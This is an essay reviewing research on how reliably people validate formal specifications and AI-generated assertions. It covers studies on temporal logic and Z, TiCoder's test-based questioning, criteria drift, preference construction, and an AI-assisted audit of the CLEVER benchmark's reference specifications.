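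Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.279, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, whether their answers were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to help anyone decide which answers to trust.

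In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications for a similar game, in which the blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. This time participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

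A control group answered "valid" or "invalid" directly, while two other groups first had to draw routes on the map. They had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the specification before answering "valid", or one losing route that obeyed it before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, software checked each route and rejected any that broke the rules.

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The control group scored 62%, the group that drew routes without feedback 66%, and the group that drew routes with feedback 67%. These differences were not statistically significant, even though the groups that drew routes spent about twice as long on the task. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

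The routes show how people went wrong. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were meant to obey, in some cases because people had stopped trying. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who correctly rejected it. So some people understood the rules well enough to follow them, but wrongly concluded from three successes that the specification was valid. Others rejected an invalid specification because of a route that it did not allow, reaching the right answer for a bad reason.

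Hurley and colleagues did not find the earlier bias towards approval. One possible reason is that, in two of the three groups, an approval took three routes and a rejection only one.

It would be a mistake to conclude from the two averages that readers improved from 45% to 65%. The experiments differed in several ways that affect the score:

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
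| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Specifications per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols in a specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| People left out of the analysis for giving up | none reported | 8 |
| Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | 45% ± 20% | 65% ± 15% |

In the first experiment, a participant who correctly judged a specification invalid but chose the wrong reason scored nothing, whereas in the second, that judgment alone would have earned the mark.

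Both experiments also made one part of validation easier than usual, because the intent was to win the game and the participants knew exactly what counted as winning. They made their errors in reading the rules and working out the consequences.

### Misreading Z and temporal logic

*Reasoning about formal software specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1996) reports signs that people make many of the same faulty inferences in formal notation as in ordinary language. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter's experiments showed that even computer scientists trained in Z, a specification notation based on logic and set theory, have a *matching bias*, which means they treat a case as relevant to a rule because it contains the same terms, even when the rule does not apply to it. Years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

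In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) tested 25 students who had spent about two months learning Z. The students correctly answered 89% of the questions about mathematical symbols and 79% of those about implications, which are statements of the form "if A, then B". They got 83% right when the implications were simple and 66% when one implication contained another. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer concluded that Vinter's findings do not necessarily hold, since most readers understood implications.

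The students did worst, at 63%, on operations whose description did not cover every situation. In most programming languages, a variable that an instruction does not mention keeps its value, but in Z, an operation can leave part of the system's state unconstrained, and that part may then take any value. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read the specifications as if they were programs. This mistake is dangerous in a reviewer, who may approve a specification because they assume it contains a condition that is missing.

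Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, found similar additions among readers of linear temporal logic, an older relative of STL that describes sequences of states. They began the study after a speaker at a research colloquium made a mistake while introducing the logic and the audience did not notice, even though some of them knew the logic. They gave questions to students in an applied logic course and to 29 researchers who had used the logic.

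When translating formulas into English, the two main groups of students made errors in 23% and 24% of their answers, and the researchers in 15%. All three groups made more errors when writing formulas from English, with rates of 47% for both student groups and 28% for the researchers. Reading a specification is therefore easier than writing one, but it is still error-prone, even for the researchers.

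Many of the errors followed patterns. The table shows how three of these patterns apply to a panel of lights and what each could lead a reviewer to do.

| Formula in words | What it means | Common misreading | Possible result in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red until Green | Green must come on at some point, and Red stays on until then | Green may never come on | Approving a statement that rejects acceptable behaviour |
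| Red until Green | Red may stay on after Green comes on | Red must go off when Green comes on | Approving a statement that accepts unwanted behaviour |
| If Red, then Red three steps later | The condition applies only at the start | The condition applies at every moment | Approving a statement that accepts unwanted behaviour |

Half the students in one group and 9 of the 11 in another showed the first misreading at least once. People also often applied a correct condition to the wrong moment.

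Two readers with the same misconception about "until" have a shared blind spot, so the second reader's approval adds little.

### Programmers judging assertions written by AI

In the experiments with games and lights, people wrote the test material or derived it from learning algorithms. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a function, its English description and a postcondition, and asked whether the postcondition captured the function's behaviour. The postconditions came from the collection that Endres and colleagues generated with the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kaufman and Murali counted a postcondition as correct if it was sound, meaning that it accepted every right result, and asked about completeness separately.

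The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted who would do better.

The biggest difference occurred with a function that takes two lists and returns the values they share, sorted and without repeats. Here `ret` is the function's result:

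```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

For the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], the right result is [1]. The assertion builds a comparison list by keeping each element of the first list that also appears in the second list and occurs once in the result. Both copies of 1 pass this test, so the assertion compares [1] with [1,1] and rejects the right answer. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion said it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function approved it.

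Kaufman and Murali then asked ten more programmers to think aloud. Many compared the assertion with the description one clause at a time. That method works when a whole requirement is missing, but in the example every requirement seems to have a clause. The assertion sorts, looks in both lists and checks that something occurs once, so a reader who checks these parts one by one may not notice that they don't work together.

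English explanations of the assertions gave no overall benefit. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, the programmers were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when they had no explanation. That difference was not statistically significant, but the difference between incomplete and exact explanations was. Incomplete explanations also made the programmers more confident than they were with no explanation. The same could happen with tools that translate a formula back into English for the user to approve.

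The programmers did have some sense of how much an assertion covered. They tended to rate an assertion as more complete when it could catch more of the deliberately introduced bugs, but the correlation was only 0.18.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and newer ones probably write fewer incorrect assertions. Reviewers would then have fewer errors to catch, but they wouldn't be any better at catching them. The experiment also used equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions and left out trivial or very long ones, so error rates in everyday review could differ.

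A study with no known errors in its material cannot measure this weakness. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), people rated Gherkin specifications that language models had written from food-safety laws. Gherkin describes required behaviour in short scenarios of structured English. In 120 ratings, people found the specification mostly or fully relevant 95% of the time and mostly or fully complete 94% of the time, and they judged only three specifications implausible. These ratings could mean that the specifications were good or that the readers approved nearly everything.

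### How much an approval is worth

The value of an approval depends on how often the reader also approves bad statements. Take a reader who approves 80% of good statements and 60% of bad ones. These are invented figures for illustration. If 100 good and 100 bad statements arrive, the reader approves 80 of the good and 60 of the bad. The share of good statements among those approved is

80 / (80 + 60) ≈ 57%

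Before the review, a statement had a 50% chance of being good, so approval raises that chance by only seven percentage points. A rejection is more informative here. The reader rejects 20 good statements and 40 bad ones, so a rejected statement has a 33% chance of being good.

The rates that Kaufman and Murali measured give almost the same result. Their programmers approved 74% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so with equal numbers of each, an approved postcondition would have a 59% chance of being correct. In the invented case, a reader who approved every good statement would raise the figure from 57% to only 62.5%. A reader who still approved 80% of the good statements but only 10% of the bad ones would raise it to 89%.

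Adding readers of the same kind is an inefficient remedy. If the readers in the invented case made their errors independently, it would take eleven approvals to raise a 50% chance above 95%. Real readers' errors are not independent, because some mistakes are hard for nearly everyone to catch. If every incorrect assertion had a 51% chance of getting past each reader, it would get past three readers about 13% of the time. The assertion about shared values, which got past 90% of readers, would get past three about 73% of the time.

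Another check of the same kind may barely help the person, so she needs a reader who is good at noticing the errors that earlier readers miss.

### What specialists can do

These experiments may understate what review can achieve. Most participants in the robot studies had no training in formal methods, and all were new to the task. Siu told MIT News (2023) that even people who work on formal methods are not really trained to check specifications in this way. His team did not claim to have measured how people validate real robots. The participants also worked alone, whereas a specialist at work may know the system well, have days to spend on a specification, and be able to run tests and discuss doubts with colleagues.

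Real specifications are also much longer than those in the experiments, which Siu compared to a paragraph of text at most. Specialists do make such mistakes. Some specifications that experts wrote as references for scoring other specifications have turned out to be wrong.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of specialist review in *AuXSpec*. They used language models to write Lean specifications for 300 programming problems. One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, then checked each specification against its problem description. This was a structured inspection, in which the reader goes through the parts of a text in a fixed order and answers a set question about each.

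Each file had a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition. It also had a second version of the postcondition that a computer could run, and a program. The questions included these:

- Does the precondition admit exactly the inputs that the problem allows?
- Does the postcondition contain every condition that the problem places on the answer?
- Does the executable version accept the same outputs as the postcondition?

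To record an error, the reviewer had to provide a test case that exposed it, a written explanation and a corrected file that passed the existing tests. Automated tests and AI judges had already accepted every file the reviewer checked.

Wang and colleagues eventually knew of 14 errors in the specifications. The review had caught 12 of them, or 86%, well above the 49% in the experiment with Python programmers. But most of the 14 were known because the review had found them, and nobody knows how many errors remain undiscovered. A fairer test uses only errors found another way. Attempts to prove that the two versions of each postcondition agreed exposed five errors, and the reviewer caught three of those, though five cases are too few for a reliable rate.

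One of the two errors that the reviewer missed was in a line of this form:

```
∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B
```

The intended meaning is that, for every i below n, A holds exactly when B holds. Lean instead parses the line as "(if i < n, then A) exactly when B". As a result, the postcondition rejected every output, including the right ones. Wang and colleagues note that the text "reads correctly", and a reader who follows the natural grouping has no reason to suspect an error.

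A second review covered 100 specifications written by the group's trained models and accepted by automatic checks. Two reviewers read 60 each, without seeing which model had written a specification or how it had done on the tests. They confirmed 90 and found errors in 10. On the 20 specifications that both read, they agreed every time and found the same two errors. All ten errors were missing limits on the valid inputs, such as a guarantee that the answer fits into a 32-bit integer. Random tests had missed them because random inputs rarely come close to such limits.

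These results show that careful specialists can find errors that automatic checks miss. They do not show how much the structure contributed, because nobody reviewed the same files without the questions. Reviewers also have to produce a case that proves each error they record, but when they approve a file they produce nothing that anyone else can check.

A reviewer could try the specification on particular cases before approving it. The postcondition rejected everything, so trying it on one correct output would have revealed the wrongly grouped line. Tools such as TiCoder, which asks a user to approve or reject tests, rely on this kind of judgement, so the user does not have to read the formula.

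## A person judges examples instead of the statement

A programmer who cannot tell whether an assertion excludes repeated numbers can still look at [1,2,3,4] and say that it is not what she wanted. She is judging a result, so she does not have to work out what the assertion implies or find a second text to explain it.

Judging examples might end the regress because the person consults no written criterion that could be wrong, and other people normally take her word about what she wants. A test such as `f([1,2,3,2,4]) == [1,2,3,4]` is still a short statement that she could misread, but it leaves much less room for error than a postcondition covering every possible list.

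But each verdict covers only one case, so it matters which cases she sees. People do not seem to be good at choosing them. In the second robot-game experiment, participants who drew their own routes judged the specifications hardly better than those who drew none. A program can choose the cases instead.

### How TiCoder chooses its questions

TiCoder first appeared in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a later version and try it out on programmers. It works like this:

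1. The user describes a function in English and gives its name and inputs.
2. A language model writes a batch of candidate programs and, separately, a batch of tests. Each test pairs an input with a proposed output, which may be wrong.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and records which candidates pass.
4. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
5. The user answers "yes" if the proposed output is right, "no" if it is wrong, and "undefined" if the function was never meant to handle that input. In one variant, the user also supplies the right output.
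6. TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict the answer and returns to step 4, until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests.

At the end the user has the tests she approved and a ranked list of the candidates that survived.

To find the most even division, TiCoder gives each test a score. If p candidates pass the test and f fail it, the score is

min(p, f) / max(p, f)

A test that splits the candidates evenly scores 1. A test that every candidate passes scores 0, because a "yes" would discard none of them. The count leaves out candidates that crash on the input.

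Lahiri illustrates the procedure with a request to find the shared elements of two lists. The user sees two tests, one proposing [2,3] for the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], and the other proposing [2,2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3]. Suppose the model has written these four candidates, which are invented here to show the steps:

| Candidate returns | For [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | For [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] |
|---|---|---|
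| A: each shared value once | [2,3] | [2] |
| B: every element of the first list that is also in the second | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| C: each shared value as often as both lists contain it | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| D: values in the same position in both lists | [ ] | [2] |

Three candidates pass the test that proposes [2,3] and one fails it, so the test scores 1/3. Two pass the test that proposes [2,2] and two fail it, so that test scores 1 and TiCoder asks about it first. The user says "no", which removes B and C. The other test separates A from D, and her "yes" removes D, so she is left with A without having read any code.

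If she had said "yes" to [2,2], B and C would have remained, and neither test distinguishes them. TiCoder would have needed another input, such as the pair [1,2,2] and [2,3], for which B returns [2,2] and C returns [2].

### How many answers it takes

Suppose a request has eight equally likely readings and the model has written one candidate for each. A yes/no question that splits the candidates evenly leaves four, whichever answer the user gives. A second such question leaves two, and a third leaves one. In general, n equally likely readings need log₂ n such questions, so ten are enough for about a thousand readings.

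Questions that split the readings unevenly are less efficient. If each test singled out just one of the eight readings, the user would need about 4.4 answers on average and sometimes seven. Supplying the output can be faster than answering "yes" or "no", because a single output identifies the right reading if all eight give different outputs for the same input.

One wrong answer is enough to spoil the result. TiCoder immediately discards the reading the user had in mind, and her later answers cannot bring it back. After the third question, one candidate remains. It agrees with everything she said, but it is the wrong program. If she has a 90% chance of getting each answer right, and her errors are independent, she keeps the right reading through all three questions with probability

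0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

Fakhoury and colleagues call unreliable answers a critical risk and say that users must be able to skip a test. A wrong answer makes the tool delete the correct program, whereas skipping only wastes one question. A tool could tolerate wrong answers better by moving contradicted candidates down the list instead of deleting them, and by asking a few extra questions to confirm earlier answers.

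### The study with fifteen programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers three small Python tasks each. Every task came with a description and five programs. GPT-3.5 had written four of the programs, all faulty, and the fifth was a correct one from the same collection as the task. The programmers had to say which program, if any, was correct.

The programmers used a different assistant for each task. One showed them all five programs. Another first asked them to judge two tests and removed the programs that contradicted their answers. The third showed only the tests' inputs and asked them to fill in the outputs. To succeed, the programmers had to answer the tests correctly and then pick the right program.

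| | All five programs shown | Verdicts on tests | Outputs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Self-reported cognitive load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not. Cognitive load, which includes mental demand and stress, fell significantly with both assistants that used tests. The differences in time could be due to chance.

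One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with 0 as the output accepted it, but when the assistant left the output blank, half the programmers wrote 3, presumably because they started counting from the first number in the list. Nobody had to judge a test with 3 as the output, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might have accepted that too. The high score for verdicts may therefore depend partly on which outputs the model proposed.

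The conditions also favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose tasks for which the model could write useful tests, and they arranged the programs so that correct answers would always remove one or two of them. Removing programs makes guessing easier, since a blind guess is more likely to succeed among three programs than among five, but this cannot explain most of the improvement. The programmers could not change the request or edit the programs. Lahiri later described them as professional developers, but the original list shows nine of the fifteen in academia.

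More important for the regress, the programmers worked from a written description of someone else's intent, and an interviewer answered their questions about it. The study therefore measured how well people apply another person's intent to examples, which is harder in one respect than applying their own, because they first have to understand it.

In a larger experiment without people, Fakhoury and colleagues used a reference program to answer TiCoder's questions on 591 benchmark tasks. On MBPP, a collection of beginners' Python problems, a program from GPT-4-32k was correct 67% of the time without questions. TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct 82% of the time after one yes/no answer and 84% after five, so most of the benefit came from the first answer. The average improvement given in the abstract is about 46 percentage points within five questions, but the detailed results average only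 33.5 points, even when the reference program supplies outputs. These figures are upper limits for real users, because the reference program's answers always match its own behaviour. The models are also old, and better ones leave less room for improvement.

### Scoring a specification on examples

Examples can test both programs and specifications. In 2024 Lahiri proposed two measures that need only a set of tests, T, each with an input i and a correct output o. Both measures can be used before the program is written.

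A specification is *sound on T* if it accepts o for every pair (i, o) in T. To measure completeness, a tool alters each correct output in several ways and counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects:

completeness on T = altered outputs rejected / all altered outputs

The tool runs an ordinary assertion on each output. Specifications in Dafny may contain phrases such as "for every x", which a computer cannot always run directly. For these specifications, Lahiri replaces the body of the program with a fixed input and output and uses the verifier to check whether the specification holds for that pair.

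His main example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for the shared-elements task. With the names changed and the notation slightly simplified, it is:

```
ensures forall v :: v in out ==> (v in a && v in b)
ensures forall m, n :: 0 <= m < n < |out| ==> out[m] != out[n]
```

The first line requires every value in the result to be in both input lists, and the second forbids repeats. The researchers who reviewed it by hand labelled it strong. But `==>` means "if … then" and works in one direction only. Nothing requires a shared value to appear in the result, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies both lines. Changing the first `==>` to `<==>`, which means "exactly when", repairs it. For the inputs [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the two versions behave as follows:

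| Output | Correct? | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4,5] | yes | accepts | accepts |
| [5,4] | yes | accepts | accepts |
| [6] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [4,5,4] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [4] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | no | accepts | rejects |

The original specification scores 0.5 for completeness on the four wrong outputs in the table and scored 0.6 on Lahiri's alterations. It would have scored 0 if every alteration had dropped an element, and 1 if every alteration had inserted a number from outside both lists. An alteration can also produce a correct answer. If the tool had changed [4,5] to [5,4], the repaired specification would have scored lower for correctly accepting it. So the score is only as informative as the alterations, and Lahiri wants them to resemble mistakes that people and models make.

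His tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. Its scores mostly agreed with the labels reviewers had given by hand, but it found at least two more specifications that were weaker than their "strong" label implied. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but required only that no difference be greater than the result. For [1,5,9], it would accept 100 as well as the correct answer, 8.

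The tool also rejected a few correct specifications. In one case, the test gave the cube of 5 as 25. The researchers had made this error when they copied the tests from Python to Dafny.

This approach therefore relies on the tests being right instead of the specification. That is an improvement, because almost anyone can see that 25 is not the cube of 5, while expert reviewers overlooked the missing half of an implication. But the error in the cube test still survived because nobody looked at it closely enough. A test ends the regress only for someone who has judged it, and a tool that computes scores from a file of tests relies on whoever wrote the file.

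### What the verdicts leave open

Any finite set of tests leaves other inputs unchecked, so a program can easily be right on the short lists the user saw and fail on an empty or very long one.

The candidates may also not include the program the user wants. Suppose she wants only the values that occur exactly once in each list. She would approve [2,3] for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], and reject [2,2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], just as Lahiri's user did. TiCoder would then leave her with candidate A, which returns [2] for the second pair, where she wanted an empty list. If she had supplied the empty list as the right output instead of only rejecting [2,2], TiCoder would have discarded all four candidates, and she would have seen that none of them was right.

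Sampling more programs makes such gaps rarer but does not remove them. For GPT-4-32k on MBPP, about 13% of the tasks had no correct program among 100 candidates, so no answers could have selected one. Candidates from one model can also all miss the same reading of a request. If they all implement "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy of each number, every test on which they agree scores 0, so TiCoder's scoring gives no priority to a question about the other reading. Lahiri adds that generating enough different candidates becomes expensive for large programs.

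TiCoder can also choose unhelpful questions. For a function that needs a list with at least one element, the highest-ranked test used an empty list. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. TiCoder ignored the crashes and gave the test a score of 8/11. The right answer was "undefined", which removes no candidates.

Some outcomes are too hard for the user to judge. Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of a test that proposes a value for the hundredth prime number. The user knows what she wants but cannot readily tell whether the value is correct. Other outcomes take time to appear. A travel plan may look good on screen and turn out badly once someone tries to book it.

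Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension to measure how people's verdicts on AI conversations change over time. Eight people rated their conversations with AI systems straight away, and in 71 of 182 cases they rated them again after an event, such as a booking confirmation, suggested that they had acted on the advice. Trust changed most clearly, and it mostly fell. Participants said they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options. With eight people and six kinds of rating, the statistical evidence for the change in trust is weak (p = 0.045). Still, a first verdict on such advice is partly a prediction, which later events can show to be wrong even if the person's intent never changes.

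### Criteria that change during the judging

TiCoder is built on the assumption that the user already has an intent and only has to apply it to examples. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people partly work out what they want while judging examples.

Nine people who build products with language models tried a tool called EvalGen. GPT-3.5 had picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets, under instructions not to extract hashtags. The participants chose criteria for a good answer and marked GPT-3.5's answers as good or bad. Meanwhile, EvalGen generated automatic checks for each criterion and selected the ones that best matched the marks.

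Participants kept changing their criteria. Some added new ones when they saw a kind of bad answer they had not expected, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they required only that most of the items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to judge answers, but the judging also helps them decide what the criteria should be.

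Two participants interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one did not want Nike extracted at all, while the other wanted it extracted without the # symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second participant. A participant who began to doubt the rule after seeing both kinds of output said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

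One participant twice marked an answer as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, even though they didn't think it was bad. This weakens the idea that a person can judge a single case without a criterion. After enough cases, a person may judge by a rule drawn from their earlier verdicts instead of reacting to the output, and that rule can be wrong like any other.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would have settled the criteria, because the participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep testing the standard. Their evidence comes from only nine people, who worked for up to 40 minutes. Most of them used the task the researchers provided, and someone with no use for a list of names from tweets may have little intent to begin with. People judging something they need for their own work might change their minds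 less.

Later studies found similar changes. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), people used a tool that derives scoring criteria from examples. One participant, who already had a criterion for blood loss, added the patient's age after noticing that the same loss is more serious for a child. Participants seldom deleted criteria, and the ones they deleted were too specific or overlapped with others. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts saw how an AI judge had applied their criteria and then tried to clarify the wording and the numerical scales. These experts may have known what they wanted all along and learned only that they had expressed it badly.

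### Preferences that depend on the question

Decades earlier, psychologists had raised a deeper doubt about whether people already have a preference to report. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often construct one when asked. Much of this evidence comes from *preference reversals*. For example, many people choose a 90% chance of winning $10 over a 10% chance of winning $90, but put a higher price on the second bet when they value each separately.

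If people had a fixed ranking and reported it accurately, choosing and pricing would reveal the same order. Slovic calls this principle *procedure invariance*, and he asks in what sense preferences exist when it fails. Lichtenstein and Slovic use the same example in a later book, also titled *The Construction of Preference*. Wording can also change people's choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites a well-known experiment in which people chose differently depending on whether they read about a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate.

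TiCoder's users also gave different answers when the method changed. They accepted 0 as the smallest missing number when they saw it, but half of them wrote 3 when they had to produce the number themselves. The task description determined the answer, so 3 was a mistake rather than a constructed preference. By contrast, nothing outside the person makes one order of the bets right.

Programming requests can raise either kind of question. The programmer presumably did not invent her objection to [1,2,3,4] when she saw the output. But if she had not already decided whether order matters, her answer about [4,3,1] could depend on how someone asks.

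### An unfinished intent is still an intent

The possible outputs divide into those she would accept, those she would reject and those she has not decided about. She refines her intent by deciding about more of them while keeping her earlier verdicts. If she had no intent, every output would be undecided, and no specification could be wrong about what she wants. Someone who rejects [1,2,3,4] without hesitation has some intent, even if she has not made up her mind about order.

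The participant who added the patient's age was refining an intent in this sense, unless the new criterion reversed scores that had seemed clearly right. Relaxing the rule about proper nouns is harder to classify, because answers that had counted as bad now counted as good. The participants may have lowered their standards to suit the model. It is equally possible that they never minded one stray item, in which case their written criterion was too strict from the start and they found the error by judging examples. Their marks alone are not enough to tell which happened.

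Some evidence suggests that people's priorities are more stable than their individual verdicts. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, a median of 23 days apart, among other AI-generated ideas. Agreement between the two overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. A change in one researcher's rating had to exceed about 4.4 points on a 10-point scale to be confidently distinguished from noise. But the weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable.

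Zhang and colleagues also tuned the AI system to the first set of ratings. Its ideas seemed to improve in the second round, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. That correction is uncertain, because the average change was only 0.44 points and could have been due to chance. Rating a research idea is much less clear-cut than checking a short list of numbers, so programmers' verdicts on tests may be steadier.

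When the programmer decides about order for the first time, she has no earlier intent to check her answer against, so the regress does not restart. But whoever asks the question can influence her decision. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people form preferences while using an AI system, the system helps produce the signals it is meant to satisfy. High approval could then mean that the system serves people well or that it has led them to want what it offers.

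This influence can be deliberate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people and designing questions so that people's answers fit the mathematical model of preference a learning algorithm assumes. Changing the question alone could shift the preferences people expressed, though the effect varied with the task and the preference model. Such answers may be easier for the algorithm to learn from, but they are weaker evidence of what the person wanted beforehand.

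As a precaution based on Slovic's principle, a tool could show the programmer [4,3,1] on its own and later beside [1,3,4]. If she accepts it both times, her answer probably does not depend on the presentation. If she accepts it only once, the tool should tell her that her answers differ and ask her to decide whether order matters, instead of treating either answer as what she meant all along.

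## Comparing the statement with a second version of it

Asking the programmer takes her time, and she can judge only a few outputs. If someone writes a second specification from the same request, a prover can try to compare the two for every input without consulting her. Two versions that both capture her intent accept the same outputs. If one accepts an output that the other rejects, at least one is wrong, unless she has not yet decided whether that output is acceptable.

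Agreement between the two versions is harder to interpret than disagreement. Each version supports the other, which is the kind of circular reasoning the ancient sceptics objected to. Agreement is not proof, but it can be good evidence, as when two witnesses who have never spoken to each other give the same account.

Agreement between two versions is better evidence when their errors are less likely to match. Suppose each of two writers captures the intent 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and only one wrong reading is possible. Both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 64/68 ≈ 94% of the time. If there are five equally common wrong readings, the writers choose the same wrong one in only 0.8% of cases, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. But if the second writer repeats every mistake the first one makes, they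 always agree and are right only 80% of the time. This is a real possibility when one model writes both versions.

### Equivalence with a reference specification

A *reference specification* is one that people take as correct and use to score others. CLEVER, a benchmark that Thakur and colleagues released in 2025, has 161 tasks adapted from HumanEval. Each task has an English description and a reference specification written by a person in Lean. A model reads the description and writes its own specification. It then receives the reference and must prove the two equivalent. CLEVER accepts the model's specification only if Lean can check a complete proof. The model must also write a program and prove that it satisfies the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed all these steps for one of the 161 tasks.

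In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) reran the benchmark with three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent that could not prove equivalence could report, with a supporting argument, that one of the specifications contradicted the description or the test cases, or that the two followed different but defensible readings. Sosso and colleagues counted a generated specification as valid if the agent found it an acceptable reading of the description, even if it did not match the reference.

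| Agent | Entries with a specification judged valid | Entries with a specification proved equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 |

These totals count an entry if any of an agent's runs succeeded, and Claude had an extra run. In its first run, Claude proved equivalence for 59 entries and ran out of time on 4. For the rest, it attributed the mismatch to the reference alone in 66 entries, to a difference in interpretation in 22, and to its own specification in 10. In one of those 10, the reference was also wrong.

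Sosso and colleagues combined Claude's runs, inspected its arguments, and concluded that the reference was arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 entries. In another 13, the reference was sound but the description allowed a different defensible reading. They sent every finding to the CLEVER team, which accepted them all and is correcting the benchmark.

Many of the errors came from writing formulas in Lean. Fifteen references had "and" between two conditions where they needed "if … then", or a similar mistake. The reference for a task about remainders after division by p required the program to ensure that p was positive, which no program can do when the input p is 0. Another 12 references had missing parentheses, like the wrongly grouped line that Wang's specialist reviewer overlooked.

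In 21 references, the formula described the wrong task. One reference for an encryption task required the program to decrypt, and another required the smallest prime when the description specified the largest. Entry 26, the remove-duplicates task, had a subtler fault. Lean can supply a default value when a formula looks up a position beyond the end of a list. The reference did not exclude such positions, so it could accept an output containing a number that was not in the input.

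An earlier check by Feng and colleagues found far fewer faults. They used property-based testing, in which a computer generates many inputs and looks for violations of a stated property. It flagged 18 entries, 16 of them because the postcondition was too weak. Proving programs correct was not enough to expose the faults either. Claude wrote programs for 34 of the flawed entries and proved that they satisfied the faulty references. It could see the reference while writing each program, so it could follow the reference even where the reference departed from the description. Writing a second specification from the description alone exposed more faults because the writer had not seen the first one.

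### Two impossible specifications count as equivalent

CLEVER's test of equivalence has a loophole. Write P(f, x) for "program f satisfies the generated specification on input x", and Q(f, x) for the same claim about the reference. The theorem that the model has to prove is

for every f: (for every x, P(f, x)) ↔ (for every x, Q(f, x))

In words, any program that satisfies one specification on all inputs must also satisfy the other on all inputs. This sounds right, but consider two invented specifications for removing duplicates:

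- P: the input has at least one element, and the output keeps one copy of each number.
- Q: the input has at least one element, and the output leaves out every number that occurs more than once.

P and Q both contain the "and" mistake. No program can satisfy either one on the empty list, so no program satisfies either on every input. Both sides of the theorem are therefore false for every program, which makes the equivalence true. Lean would accept the proof even though, on the usual example, P requires [1,2,3,4] and Q requires [1,3,4].

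Claude proved two equivalences of this kind during the audit. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications one input at a time:

for every f and every x: P(f, x) ↔ Q(f, x)

This version fails for the invented pair, because a program that returns [1,3,4] for [1,2,3,2,4] satisfies Q but not P on that input. The benchmark could instead require a working program for each specification, which would show that the specification can be satisfied.

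### Who checked the standard

CLEVER used its references to decide whether other specifications were right, and half of the references needed correction. As the regress argument predicts, the standard used for checking needed checking too. But the series of checks did not have to continue indefinitely. When the agents claimed that a reference was wrong, they typically gave a concrete counterexample, such as p = 0, which a person can examine without trusting the agent. The people who built CLEVER examined the claims about their benchmark and agreed.

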